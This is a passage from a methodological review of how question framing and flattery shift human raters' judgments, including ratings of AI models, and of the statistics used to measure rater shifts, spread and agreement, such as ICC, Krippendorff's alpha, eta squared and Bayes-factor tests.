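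DeKay's best explanation for the remaining effect is that "400 people are not saved" sounds milder than "no people are saved". When outcomes are framed as gains, the certain option contains the milder phrase, so it looks slightly better than the gamble. When they are framed as losses, the certain option's good news is that "200 people do not die", which sounds weaker than the gamble's "no people die", so the gamble looks better. DeKay estimated that such negated phrases make the good and bad sides of the certain option 0.61 times as far apart as those of the gamble. The theory then predicts a remaining effect that is 39% (1 − 0.61) of the standard one. The observed gaps give 42% (9.9 ÷ 23.7). DeKay added this version of the theory after planning the study, but it also fit data from two earlier samples with the same value of 0.61.

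People who write instructions for raters can use this result by giving both the number of questions a chatbot got right and the number it got wrong, such as 70 right and 30 wrong. A rater told only that it got 70 right has to work out the rest. Giving both numbers should remove a good part of the framing effect, though perhaps not all of it.

### Statements that people agree or disagree with

Many questionnaires ask people how far they agree with a statement. Bloem and Rahman (2024), in *What I say depends on how you ask*, tested this format in a mobile banking survey of 3,931 people in Bangladesh. They wrote a positive and a negative version of each of six statements, and each respondent saw three positive and three negative statements. An answer counted as favourable if the person agreed with a positive statement or disagreed with a negative one.

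| Positive version | Negative version | Extra favourable answers with the positive version (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to use | Hard to use | 21.0 |
| Trustworthy | Not trustworthy | 17.7 |
| Safe for transactions | Unsafe for transactions | 16.5 |
| Safe for saving money | Unsafe for saving money | 13.9 |
| For someone like me | Not for someone like me | 8.8 |
| Not too expensive | Too expensive | 6.7 |

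The positive version drew more favourable answers every time, as one would expect if some people tend to agree with whatever they read. The statements in each pair aren't exact opposites, since someone who finds mobile banking neither easy nor hard could honestly reject both. That person would count as unfavourable under the positive version and favourable under the negative one, which makes the gap smaller. The tendency to agree may therefore be stronger than it appears from the table.

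The standard remedy is to mix positive and negative statements so that the tendency cancels out. Both versions of this survey did so, but the tendency didn't fully cancel out because the six gaps differ in size. Bloem and Rahman combined the answers into an index of attitudes, where zero is roughly the average for the whole sample. Heads of households averaged −0.33 with one version of the questionnaire and +0.05 with the other. A researcher would have concluded that they were unusually sceptical of mobile banking if using only the first version, but about average if using only the second.

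Bloem and Rahman recommend giving the two versions to random halves of the sample and reporting both results as the ends of a range. This shows the size of the wording effect, but the true figure may still lie outside the range if both versions push answers in the same direction.

### Claims in more persuasive words

The studies so far concern choices and attitudes, which often have no correct answer. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) tested framing on factual claims, which people can get wrong. A language model rewrote each claim in five styles, and a second model checked that the main assertion had stayed the same. One version of "Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas," for example, added "It is widely acknowledged that" to the beginning. Other versions appealed to an unnamed authority, to emotion or to prestige,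 or used sensational language.

The human test used 40 claims, half of them true, each in six versions, including the original. Each of 120 people judged 20 claims without looking anything up, and nobody saw two versions of the same claim. Overall, people accepted 70% of the true claims and 55% of the false ones.

The share of false claims that people accepted varied significantly with the style (p = 0.038), but the share of true claims they accepted did not (p = 0.23). De Lima and colleagues conclude that framing mainly affects whether people accept false claims. However, the two effects are close in size. The reported statistics imply an association between style and answer of about 0.10 for false claims and 0.08 for true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. That only one result passes the usual threshold of 0.05 is weak evidence that the effects differ. The test also assumes that each person's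 judgments are independent of one another, which can make a chance difference look more reliable than it is.

Familiarity with the topic didn't protect people from accepting false claims. In the original plain wording, 66% of those who called themselves familiar with the topic accepted false claims, compared with 52% of those who were unfamiliar. Familiar readers also accepted the emotional and prestigious versions more than half of the time, and the authoritative and sensational versions close to half of the time. Since their acceptance of the plain wording was already well above half, these results don't establish that any style made them more gullible.

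### What people hear about a model before using it

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. An introductory page named a model and gave its release year and its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of the people read about the model they would actually use, a third read about a better one (so theirs was "oversold"), and a third read about a worse one (so theirs was "undersold"). Everyone then used their model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and make up funny phrases from sets of initials.

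Before using the model, people rated how useful and easy to use they expected it to be on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.21 for oversold models, 4.05 for accurately described ones and 3.96 for undersold ones. Average ratings for intelligence, on a scale from 1 to 7, were 5.46, 5.33 and 4.79 respectively. The gap between oversold and undersold models was 0.25 points for usefulness and ease of use (d = 0.43) and 0.67 points for intelligence (d = 0.66). Most of the gap in intelligence came from underselling. Oversold models scored only 0.13 points higher than accurately described ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

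Morabito and colleagues analyse these first ratings as responses to the introductory page, but they describe the questionnaire as coming before the page. If people did fill in the questionnaire first, the page cannot have caused the gaps.

After the three tasks, ratings of oversold models had fallen and ratings of undersold models had risen, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Morabito and colleagues give no effect size for the remaining difference, but even a small gap would be notable because people with oversold models had, on average, used weaker models than people with undersold ones. The introduction therefore had to outweigh a real difference in quality.

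The quality of people's work rose with the capability of the model they actually used. GPT-5 scored each finished piece, and each step up in the actual model raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step up in framing, from undersold to accurate or from accurate to oversold, was associated with a rise of 0.14, which was not statistically significant. The study had 162 participants, too few to rule out a small effect of framing on quality. GPT-5 is also a rough measure of quality. Its scores correlated at only 0.30 with the average of three human raters, about as closely as the raters' scores correlated with each other.

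Whether the model had met people's expectations predicted how their opinion of it changed, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence, but the quality of their work did not. This is partly to be expected, since someone who has just reported disappointment is likely to lower their rating too. But it does mean that users in a survey can rate a weaker model with a modest reputation above a better one that fell short of its advertising. Morabito and colleagues advise researchers to hide which model people are using or to measure their expectations along with their ratings.

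### Why the average moves

The oldest explanation for the beef result is that the wording prompts associations, which then affect people's judgment. In *Associative effects of information framing*, Levin (1987) found that people had more favourable associations with beef when it was described by its percentage of lean than when it was described by its percentage of fat.

A related explanation, query theory, is that framing changes the order in which people think of reasons. Someone who reads "lean" looks for good points first, and the first search tends to turn up more than the second. Researchers can test this by changing the order of people's thoughts. In *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025), doing so reduced the effect of framing on choice from d = 0.92 to d = 0.39. If either explanation is right, the shift is an error, because neither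 associations nor the order of one's thoughts changes the quality of the beef.

The tendency to agree can change people's answers without changing their opinions. Someone who finds mobile banking confusing may still agree that "Mobile banking is easy to use" out of politeness or to get through the survey. Flattering questions can have the same effect.

Expectations can change a rater's opinion itself. Raters may blame a dull answer on their own poor prompt if they expect a brilliant model, or on the model if they expect a weak one. Keeping some of that expectation can be reasonable, especially after only three tasks, just as it can be when a note tells raters who wrote an essay.

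Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, extend this defence to logically equivalent descriptions, arguing that these can still differ in information because a speaker's choice of words often reveals something. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, describe an earlier experiment about a cup filled to the halfway mark. People were more likely to call it "half empty" if it had started out full, and listeners who heard "half empty" were more likely to guess that it had. Similarly, a seller who advertises beef as 75% lean implies that it is leaner than usual, so a shopper who rates it more highly is using real evidence. Sher and McKenzie therefore hold that a framing effect is irrational only if the choice of frame gives the listener no information relevant to the decision.

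Leong and colleagues tested whether such inferences can produce a framing effect by themselves. They had 414 students read about a high-school basketball player whose record was "quite unusual". Some read that he made 40% of his shots and others that he missed 60%. On a hidden scale from 0 to 10, the first group valued him at 4.93 and the second at 3.42, a large effect (d = 0.81).

Other students read the same descriptions but estimated how a typical player performs instead of rating this one. Those who read "made 40%" guessed that a typical player makes 42% of his shots, and those who read "missed 60%" guessed 49%. Leong and colleagues then gave each guess to a new student, along with a full description of the player as making 40% and missing 60%. These students valued the player at 5.50 if the guess they received came from someone who had read "made" and at 4.46 if it came from someone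 who had read "missed" (d = 0.40). The guesses alone produced a gap of about one point, compared with 1.5 points for the frame itself. The words "quite unusual" may have strengthened both effects by suggesting that the typical player was far from 40%. In a second experiment, framing had less effect on people who knew a lot about basketball, presumably because they already knew what a typical player does.

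The more recent *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,593 people. The sentence "Girls are just as good as boys at math" literally means that the two are equal, but it treats boys as the standard. In the first experiment, people who went on to pick the standard group as naturally better had scored 80% on a separate test of reading implied meanings, compared with 70% for those who picked the other group. This suggests that framing effects don't come only from careless reading. Some people also noticed the sentence's influence and partly resisted it.

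McDonald and colleagues accept that some supposedly equivalent frames may carry different information, but reply that one would have to show this case by case. The information argument also doesn't change their estimate of the average effect, because it is about whether the shift is reasonable, not how large it is.

The size of a framing effect matters to people who build benchmarks even when the shift in judgment is reasonable. Experiments randomly assign raters to read "lean" or "fat", so a rater who draws a sensible inference about the meat from the label will still be misled. Researchers can make such inferences less tempting by telling raters what a typical answer looks like, much as the basketball experts already knew what a typical player does.

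A leading question from a researcher who has read the transcript may contain a good hint, but a rater who follows it mixes the researcher's opinion into a score that should be the rater's own.

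## How to measure a rater's shift and the spread across raters

The difference between two groups' average ratings can't show whether some raters shifted more than others. To measure that, a researcher has to question the same people under both frames and then estimate how much of each person's shift would have happened even if the frame had stayed the same.

### Where disagreement came from in one dataset

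Chew and colleagues' model splits a label into a true answer and three sources of error. They tried it on VariErr, a dataset in which four annotators decided, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The annotators explained each label in writing. Two months later, they judged blind whether the labels and explanations, including their own, made sense.

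In one analysis, each sentence pair had a single correct label, the one whose explanations won the most approval, and every other label counted as an error. The estimates imply that a typical annotator made errors on about 18% of typical items. This rate rose to about 32% for items one standard deviation harder than usual, but only to about 23% for annotators one standard deviation more error-prone. The odds of an error were also nine times as high for ambiguous items, those for which the annotators had approved more than one label. This is partly true by definition, because when two labels are acceptable and only one counts as correct, choosing the other counts as an error.

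In another analysis, Chew and colleagues counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected their own explanation. The standard deviation across items fell from 0.74 to 0.05 on the model's log-odds scale, while the standard deviation across annotators rose from 0.30 to 1.19. They conclude that disagreement in this task comes largely from stable differences between people.

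Another explanation is strictness, since a harsh reviewer will reject more of their own explanations without having labelled any worse. When Chew and colleagues analysed all the judgments the four annotators made of their own and each other's work, they found that the annotators differed a great deal as judges (1.08) but hardly at all as authors (0.13). With only four annotators, one unusually strict person could also produce much of the spread.

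The estimate for passing noise, 0.22, is the hardest to interpret, because nobody labelled the same item twice. Chew and colleagues scored each label by two different rules, one of which took the later review into account, and treated the two results as repeated trials. The 0.22 therefore reflects how much the error rate depends on the scoring rule, not passing noise.

### Adding the frame to the model

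All the annotators in VariErr worked under one frame. A model for two frames needs two more terms:

score = item value + rater's leniency + common shift + rater-specific shift + repeat noise

The item value is the average score raters would give the item under the first frame, and leniency is a rater's general tendency to score high or low. Both shift terms apply only under the second frame.

Suppose the man's reasoning has an item value of 5, and one rater is generous by a point. A flattering question adds 1.5 points for the average rater and 2 for this one. Leaving noise aside, this rater gives a 6 after the neutral question and an 8 after the flattering one. Subtracting the first from the second cancels both the item value and the leniency, so a harsh rater and a generous one can have the same framing shift.

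Noise doesn't cancel. Let sigma be the standard deviation of the repeat noise in a single rating. If a rater gives n ratings under each frame, the noise in each average has a variance of sigma²/n, and subtracting one average from the other adds the two variances together. Let tau be the standard deviation of the raters' true shifts (unrelated to Kendall's tau). Then:

variance of observed shifts = tau² + 2 sigma²/n

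Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, use a model of the same form for reaction times, with a baseline, an effect and noise for each person. The formula assumes that noise is equally large under both frames and independent from one rating to the next. A rater who remembers the earlier score and repeats it breaks the second assumption, and will seem steadier and less affected by framing than they are. The ends of the scale also limit how far a rating can shift. Someone who gave a 9 out of 10 after the neutral question can rise by only one point, so raters may differ in their shifts simply because they started from different scores.

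Noise can also make people appear to shift in the wrong direction. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word appears, and they are slower when the word spells a different colour. *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?* puts the usual slowing at about 50 milliseconds and the noise in a single response at about 200 milliseconds. With 100 responses per condition, the noise in a person's measured effect is √(2 × 200² ÷ 100), or 28 milliseconds. Even if everyone's true slowing were 50 milliseconds, about 4% of people would appear faster on the mismatched words.

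### Six raters and one large shift

Six raters might each score the man's reasoning once after a neutral question and once after a flattering one, with shifts of −1, 0, +1, +1, +2 and +5. The average shift is 8 ÷ 6, or 1.33. To calculate the variance, a researcher squares each rater's distance from the average, adds the squares to get 21.33, and divides by five, one less than the number of raters. The variance is 4.27 and the standard deviation is 2.07.

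How much of this spread is real depends on sigma. If sigma is 1, noise contributes 2 × 1², or 2, to the variance. That leaves 2.27 for tau², so tau is about 1.5. If true shifts follow a bell curve with this average and spread, about 19% of such raters truly give lower scores after flattery. If sigma is 1.5, noise contributes 4.5, more than the whole observed variance, and the estimate of tau² is −0.23. A true variance can't be negative, so this estimate suggests that noise alone could have produced the spread and that all six raters may share one true shift of about 1.3 points.

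The evidence that these raters differ at all comes from one person, the rater with the shift of +5. The variance of the other five shifts is 1.3, less than noise alone would produce on average if sigma were 1. The rater with the +5 shift may be unusually open to flattery or may have pressed the wrong key.

Six raters are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the variance runs from 1.7 to 25.7. Even if sigma were exactly 1, tau could be anything from 0 to almost 5. The interval for the average shift runs from −0.8 to 3.5, so the panel doesn't establish that flattery raises scores in general.

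### Measuring repeat noise

One rating per frame is not enough to tell whether sigma is 1 or 1.5. Asking some raters the identical question twice solves this. A rater's two answers differ only by noise, and the variance of their difference is 2 sigma², so half the average squared difference estimates sigma².

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of this kind from eight annotators, who judged how similar pairs of AI responses were on a scale from 1 to 5. Each annotator rated three pairs a second time, at least 12 items later and with the two responses in the opposite order. For overall similarity, 16 of the 24 repeated ratings matched the first, and the other 8 differed by one point. The average squared difference is 8 ÷ 24, or 0.33, so sigma is about 0.4.

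This is low, but noise alone would still have produced shifts with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points if the same annotators had given one rating under each of two frames. The estimate may be too low, since some annotators could have remembered their first answer after only twelve items. The gap in VariErr was two months.

### How many ratings each rater needs

Reliability, in this setting, is the share of the observed variance that comes from true differences between raters:

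reliability = tau² ÷ (tau² + 2 sigma²/n)

For the six raters, with sigma at 1 and one rating per frame, it is 2.27 ÷ 4.27, or 0.53. A researcher can also use this figure to estimate each rater's true shift better than the raw number does, by keeping only 53% of the rater's distance from the average, since the rest is probably noise. The shift of −1 becomes about +0.1, and the shift of +5 becomes about +3.3. The one rater whose score fell after flattery therefore has about an even chance of having a true shift above zero.

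More ratings per rater raise the reliability, but how quickly depends on the ratio of tau to sigma. Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, measured this ratio in 32 studies of the truth effect, people's tendency to believe a statement more readily if they have seen it before. The same arithmetic applies to repetition as to a change of wording, since each person rates statements under two conditions and the difference is that person's effect. The ratio ranged from 0.03 to 0.81, with a median of 0.41. At the median ratio, each person would have to rate about 48 statements per condition to reach a reliability of 0.8.

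Across 24 reaction-time tasks, Rouder and colleagues found that noise was about eight times as large as the true differences between people, which implies more than 500 trials per condition for the same reliability. The invented raters would need only four ratings per frame, because their tau is larger than their sigma, but real raters may well need more.

Too few ratings per person can also hide real patterns. A researcher may want to know whether the people most swayed by flattery on one transcript are also the most swayed on another. Rouder and colleagues give an example with typical reaction-time noise, in which the true effects of 200 hypothetical people on two tasks have a correlation of 0.78, but their observed effects have a correlation of 0.33. Recruiting more people would make the estimate of 0.33 more precise but no closer to 0.78. Statistical models that separate noise from true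 differences reduce this bias, but Rouder and colleagues found that the corrected correlations were very imprecise.

A researcher can collect the n ratings from n different transcripts instead of repeating one. This prevents raters from repeating a remembered score, but differences between the transcripts add to the noise. One of the truth-effect studies mixed obscure trivia with obvious claims, such as that the earth is a perfect square. When Zajdler and Schnuerch reanalysed it using only the obscure statements, noise fell from 0.68 to 0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the true spread between people rose from 0.02 to 0.16. Choosing transcripts of similar difficulty should help for the same reason.

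An estimate of tau from one panel may not hold for another panel, or even for the same people later. In a study that retested people after increasing delays, the true spread in the truth effect was 0.29 right after the first viewing, 0.16 after a day, 0.04 after a week and 0.02 after a month, while noise stayed at about 0.52. The spread was also larger in samples from the general public (a median of 0.25) than in student samples (0.11). *Qualitative Individual Differences are Useful, but Reliability Should be Assessed* argues more generally that reliability belongs to a set of scores from a particular population, not to a task.

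### What averaging over raters removes

When a researcher averages the shifts of k raters, the rater-specific shifts and the noise partly cancel. The variance they leave in the average is:

(tau² + 2 sigma²/n) ÷ k

The common shift doesn't appear in this formula because it is the same for every rater. With a common shift of 1.33, a tau of 1.5, a sigma of 1 and one rating per frame, the result is:

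| Number of raters | Common shift left in the average | Standard deviation from rater-specific shifts and noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.07 |
| 6 | 1.33 | 0.84 |
| 25 | 1.33 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 1.33 | 0.21 |

Suppose a team wants the score people would give after a neutral question, but all 100 of its raters read the flattering one. The pooled label will be about 1.33 points too high, even though its confidence interval is narrow.

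The best way to spend a fixed budget depends on what the researcher wants to learn. Suppose there is money for 60 ratings under each frame. If 60 raters each give one rating per frame, the average shift has a standard deviation of 0.27, compared with 0.64 if six raters each give ten. Hiring more people is therefore better for estimating the common shift. But with only one rating per frame from each person, the researcher can't tell how much raters truly differ, because the result mixes tau and sigma. A sensible compromise is to recruit many raters and have some of them answer the same question twice.

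### Standard deviation and range

The simplest measures of dispersion are the standard deviation and the range, the distance between the highest and lowest value. Both include noise when calculated from observed shifts. The range also depends on only two raters. For the six raters it is 6 points, and leaving out the rater with a shift of +5 cuts it to 3. The range also grows with the size of the panel. If shifts follow a bell curve, it is on average about 2.5 standard deviations with six raters and 5 with 100, so the larger panel appears twice as divided even though its members' shifts are no more varied.

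The spread of scores is different from the spread of shifts. Suppose four raters give a transcript 2, 4, 6 and 8 after a neutral question, and 3, 5, 7 and 9 after a flattering one. Their scores have a standard deviation of 2.6 after each question, but every rater moved up by one point, so the standard deviation of their shifts is zero. A benchmark that publishes only the spread of scores after one question doesn't show the spread of shifts.

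### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is a common measure of agreement for numerical scores. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give its general form:

ICC = variance of interest ÷ (variance of interest + unwanted variance)

When raters score several targets, researchers usually want to measure how much the targets truly differ. Anything that makes scores for the same target differ is unwanted variance. An intraclass correlation (ICC) near 1 means that differences between targets are much larger than differences between raters.

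Raters can agree perfectly under each framing of a question even when the framing shifts all their scores. Suppose three raters each score the same five transcripts 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 after a neutral question, and 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 after a flattering one. The ICC between the raters is 1 under either question, even though every score is two points higher after the flattering one.

A researcher can find the shift by treating the frames as the raters and comparing two versions of the ICC. The consistency version counts only changes in the differences between transcripts as unwanted variance, and here it is 1 because those differences stayed the same. The absolute-agreement version also counts the gap between the two columns of scores, and it is 0.56. Liljequist and colleagues advise calculating both, along with the classical version, which assumes no systematic difference. If all three are nearly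 equal, there is little sign of a systematic shift. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, there is a shift, and the classical ICC (0.43 here) is misleading.

An ICC also depends on which targets the researcher chose. If the unwanted variance is 1 and the transcripts' true values have a variance of 4, the ICC is 0.8. With a more uniform set of transcripts, whose true values have a variance of 1, the same raters would have an ICC of 0.5. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* describes the same effect in brain scans, where selecting participants with a wider range of ages can raise the ICC without making the scanner more accurate. A benchmark that mixes excellent answers with nonsense can therefore show high agreement among raters who would struggle to tell two decent answers apart. Small datasets add uncertainty, and *Some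 common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* repeats advice to use at least 30 varied observations and three raters.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha works for categories as well as numbers and for any number of raters. It compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that would arise if someone paired up scores from the dataset at random:

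alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

As with kappa, an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For unordered categories, every mismatch between labels counts equally. For ordered scales, as *K-Alpha Calculator* explains, a mismatch counts more the further apart the labels are in rank.

The same number of disagreements can give very different values of alpha, because chance disagreement depends on how common each label is. Suppose two annotators label 100 comments as toxic or not and disagree about 10 of them. If each calls half the comments toxic, chance disagreement is 50% and alpha is 1 − 10/50, or 0.80. If each calls only 10% toxic, chance disagreement is 18% and alpha is about 0.44. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* therefore warns against judging such statistics against fixed cut-offs or comparing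 them across studies.

Raters can have a low alpha even when each of them is fairly consistent. Qiu and colleagues' annotators had an alpha of only 0.37 for overall similarity, even though none of their repeated ratings moved by more than a point. Two annotators were at least two points apart in about 22% of comparisons, so the average squared difference between annotators was at least 0.88. When one annotator rated the same pair twice, it was 0.33, so repeat noise can explain at most about 40% of the disagreement. The rest presumably comes from lasting differences between annotators, such as how strict they are or how much weight they give to formatting. Agreement was higher when the same annotators judged only the form of the responses (0.61) than when they judged only the meaning (0.33).

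Alpha is also poor at detecting framing effects, because it doesn't distinguish a systematic shift from changes in both directions. If we treat the two frames as two raters, the five transcripts whose scores each rose by two points have an alpha of 0.40. Alpha would still be 0.40 if three transcripts' scores had risen by two points and the other two had fallen by two, with the same ten scores overall.

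### Eta squared

Eta squared is the share of the total variation in scores that the differences between group averages account for. In a framing experiment, each frame forms a group:

eta squared = variation between frame averages ÷ total variation

Here variation means the sum of squared distances from the overall average. In the example where four raters moved from 2, 4, 6 and 8 to 3, 5, 7 and 9, the frame averages are 5 and 6. The variation between frames is 2 and the total is 42, so eta squared is about 0.05. It is small because the raters differ so much in leniency, and repeat noise would lower it further. Partial eta squared, which in this design removes the differences in leniency first, is 1 for the same one-point shift.

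Chance alone also produces an eta squared above zero, because group averages almost never come out exactly equal. Soch (2025), in *Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination*, proves a formula for R squared, which equals eta squared when a study compares groups. If there is no true effect and the noise in the scores is normal and independent, the average value is:

(number of groups − 1) ÷ (number of scores − 1)

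If wording makes no difference, eta squared averages 1/11, or 0.09, for twelve scores under two wordings and 5/11, or 0.45, for twelve scores under six. The formula in Soch's *Variance of the coefficient of determination under the null hypothesis* (2025) gives a standard deviation of about 0.20 in the second case, so an eta squared of 0.6 would be unremarkable. Framing effects will therefore look stronger in a study that tests more wordings with few scores each, even when wording has no effect.

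Two alternatives to eta squared, epsilon squared and omega squared, subtract roughly what chance would contribute. With 12 scores under six wordings, an eta squared of 0.45 becomes an epsilon squared of 0. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends these corrected measures, while *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* notes that the correction is typically small and shrinks as samples grow. With a panel of half a dozen raters, however, the correction can reduce a large effect to zero.

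The corrected measures often come out negative in small samples. Okada's *Negative estimate of variance-accounted-for effect size* (2016) reports simulations with four groups of five scores each and a true effect of 0.01, in which the estimate was negative 55% of the time. Researchers usually report negative estimates as zero, but doing so in the simulations raised the average omega squared to 0.057, almost six times the true value. Okada recommends publishing the negative numbers so that anyone who later combines several studies doesn't overestimate the effect. The same reasoning applies to the estimate of −0.23 for tau² among the six raters.

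None of these corrections recovers the direction of an effect. *Directional nature of the product–moment correlation coefficient and some consequences* points out that eta, as researchers usually calculate it, gives only the size of an association. Eta squared is the same whether a flattering question raises or lowers every score by a point. Opposite shifts can also cancel. If the four raters' scores had moved from 2, 4, 6 and 8 to 4, 6, 4 and 6, the average would be 5 under both frames and eta squared would be 0, even though every score had changed by two points. Comparing the ICCs of the frame averages would also miss these changes, but the standard deviation of the shifts, 2.3 points, would show them.

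## Do raters shift in the same direction?

Suppose four people rate a man's reasoning after a neutral question and give it 4, 5, 6 and 7. Four others rate it after a flattering question and give it 5, 6, 7 and 8. The simplest explanation is that flattery adds one point to everyone's score, but the results would be the same if it raised three people's scores by two points (from 4, 5 and 6 to 6, 7 and 8) and lowered the fourth's from 7 to 5. Because nobody rated the reasoning after both questions, the data can't distinguish between these cases, and recruiting more people for each group wouldn't help.

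Even when the same people take part twice, the average doesn't show how many of them changed in each direction. In *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data*, Speelman and McGann (2020) invent four sets of results for 50 people who take a test twice. The average improvement is 57.36 points and highly significant in every set. Everyone improves in the first two sets, but three people get worse in the third and six in the fourth. They want researchers to report how many individuals show an effect as well as its average size. A reliable count requires several ratings per person under each frame, because noise can change the sign of a single difference.

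### People who saw both frames

Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002), in *A New Look at Framing Effects*, tested 102 people in two sessions a week apart, so that each person saw both frames. They used three kinds of framing: descriptions of a single attribute, choices between a certain option and a gamble, and messages that stress either the benefits of acting or the drawbacks of not acting. For each kind, they subtracted each person's score under the negative frame from their score under the positive one.

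The first two kinds of framing had reliable average effects, but the third did not. Levin and colleagues concluded from the distribution of individual differences that the averages were representative of individuals, although some people showed no framing effect. This counts against the averages hiding two large groups that moved in opposite directions. However, each difference contains noise, so a difference of zero doesn't prove that the frame had no effect on that person. They also found no significant relationship between people's responses to the three kinds of framing. A rater who is easily swayed by one kind may not be easily swayed by another, although noise could have hidden a weak relationship.

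People remember their first answer more easily when the gap between the two frames is shorter. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) gave 292 students both versions of two problems during a one-hour session. The two versions of the disease problem were about 50 minutes apart. The other problem, with versions about 25 minutes apart, was a choice between two political candidates. The policies stayed the same in both versions, but a different candidate represented the status quo.

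In the disease problem, 72% of students chose the same option both times. Of those who changed, 75% did so in the predicted direction, so about 21% of all students followed the frame and 7% went against it. In the election problem, 62% chose the same option both times, about 22% followed the frame and 16% went against it. Some of the students who went against the frame may have been undecided and answered differently the second time, but one answer per frame is not enough to tell.

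The students who gave the same answer twice may still have been influenced by the frame. In their first answers to the disease problem, 25% of students chose the gamble if they read about lives saved and 57% if they read about lives lost, a gap of 32 percentage points. Over both answers, the gap was about 14 points (21 − 7). The second answers must therefore have shown almost no framing effect, presumably because many students repeated their first choice. A researcher who asks the same raters a neutral and a flattering question within an hour may underestimate the framing shift for the same reason.

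*Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm* (Wyszynski and Diederich, 2023) reports an online experiment in which 262 people each answered 32 versions of the disease problem under both frames. The versions differed in the disease, the number of patients and the chance of survival. Mixing many similar problems makes it harder for people to recognise a repeated one. People had five seconds for each choice. The number of problems on which a person's choice changed with the frame ranged from none to all 32, with an average of 11.3, or 35%.

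Wyszynski and Diederich counted changes in both directions together, but the split can be calculated from their other figures. People gambled in 45.8% of choices framed as deaths and 34.5% of those framed as survival, a difference of 11.3 points. Since 35% of choices changed between frames, about 23% must have changed in the usual direction, toward gambling under the death frame, and about 12%, or about a third of all changes, in the opposite direction. Many of these opposite changes could have been hurried or random choices. Nobody saw the same problem twice under the same frame, so the study didn't measure how often choices change by chance.

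### A test for opposite directions

In *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?*, Rouder and Haaf explain how to test whether everyone's true effect has the same sign. The researcher first collects many responses from each person under both conditions and fits a model that separates true effects from noise. The next step is to compare three versions of this model:

- Everyone has the same effect.
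- People's effects differ in size, but all have the expected sign.
- People's effects follow a bell curve that can include both signs.

The comparison uses a Bayes factor:

Bayes factor = probability of the data under one version ÷ probability of the data under another

The third version allows almost any pattern of effects, so it assigns a lower probability to each particular pattern. If no rater's effect is truly reversed, the second version usually fits better. To compare these two, the researcher can calculate the probability under the third version that everyone's effect is positive, before and after seeing the data. If this probability rises from 2% to 12%, the Bayes factor is 6 in favour of the second version.

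The result depends partly on how large the researcher expected the effects and the differences between people to be. Rouder and Haaf therefore recommend repeating the test with other reasonable expectations.

Rouder and Haaf applied the test to 121 people who had done the Stroop task. Nine appeared faster when the word and its colour didn't match, the reverse of the usual effect. Yet the Bayes factor was 6.4 in favour of everyone having the usual effect, and 4.7 when they assumed larger effects and more variation. This is moderate evidence that noise produced all nine apparent reversals.

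In a second example, by contrast, people seemed to differ in the direction of their bias. The experiment asked 58 people to judge whether a striped pattern tilted left or right. When the tilt was slight, they were on average 85 milliseconds faster if it was to the right. But a model with biases in both directions fit the data about 1,700 times better than one in which everyone favoured the right. The evidence about which people favoured the left was much weaker. Six were more likely than not to do so, but the odds were at least 10 to 1 for only one of them.

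Rouder and Haaf suggest at least 100 trials per person in each condition as a rule of thumb. They doubt that some people show the opposite effect when stimuli differ only in physical strength, since nobody should respond faster to quiet tones than to loud ones. They do expect such reversals in tastes, values and some biases. A rater's response to flattery seems closer to these, but experiments would need to test whether it reverses in some raters.

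### Do some people distrust repeated statements?

*The truth revisited* (Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder, 2020) applied the same test to ratings. It reanalysed eight datasets on the truth effect, with 38,904 judgments from 1,105 people. In a typical experiment, people rated trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 6 ("definitely true"), and they had seen half of the statements before.

In five datasets, the model that allowed effects in both directions fit about 1,000 times better than the one in which repetition raised everyone's ratings. Schnuerch and colleagues conclude that a minority of people truly trust a statement less when they have seen it before. In the other three datasets, a model with a single effect shared by everyone fit best, though only narrowly in one of them. In the two clear cases, people rated the statements a week after first seeing them, whereas in the other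 six datasets they did so within a single session. Schnuerch and colleagues mention the delay as a possible explanation but say that new experiments would have to test it. One of the two datasets also had only 33 people, which makes real differences harder to detect.

The size of this minority is uncertain. The fitted bell curves imply that it is around 20% in each of the five datasets. But when Schnuerch and colleagues classified individual participants, requiring odds of at least 3 to 1, they placed only 1.3% in the minority and 69% in the group with the usual effect, leaving 29% undecided. They also caution against relying too heavily on the 20% figure, because their starting assumptions made very small differences between people unlikely and so may have exaggerated the spread.

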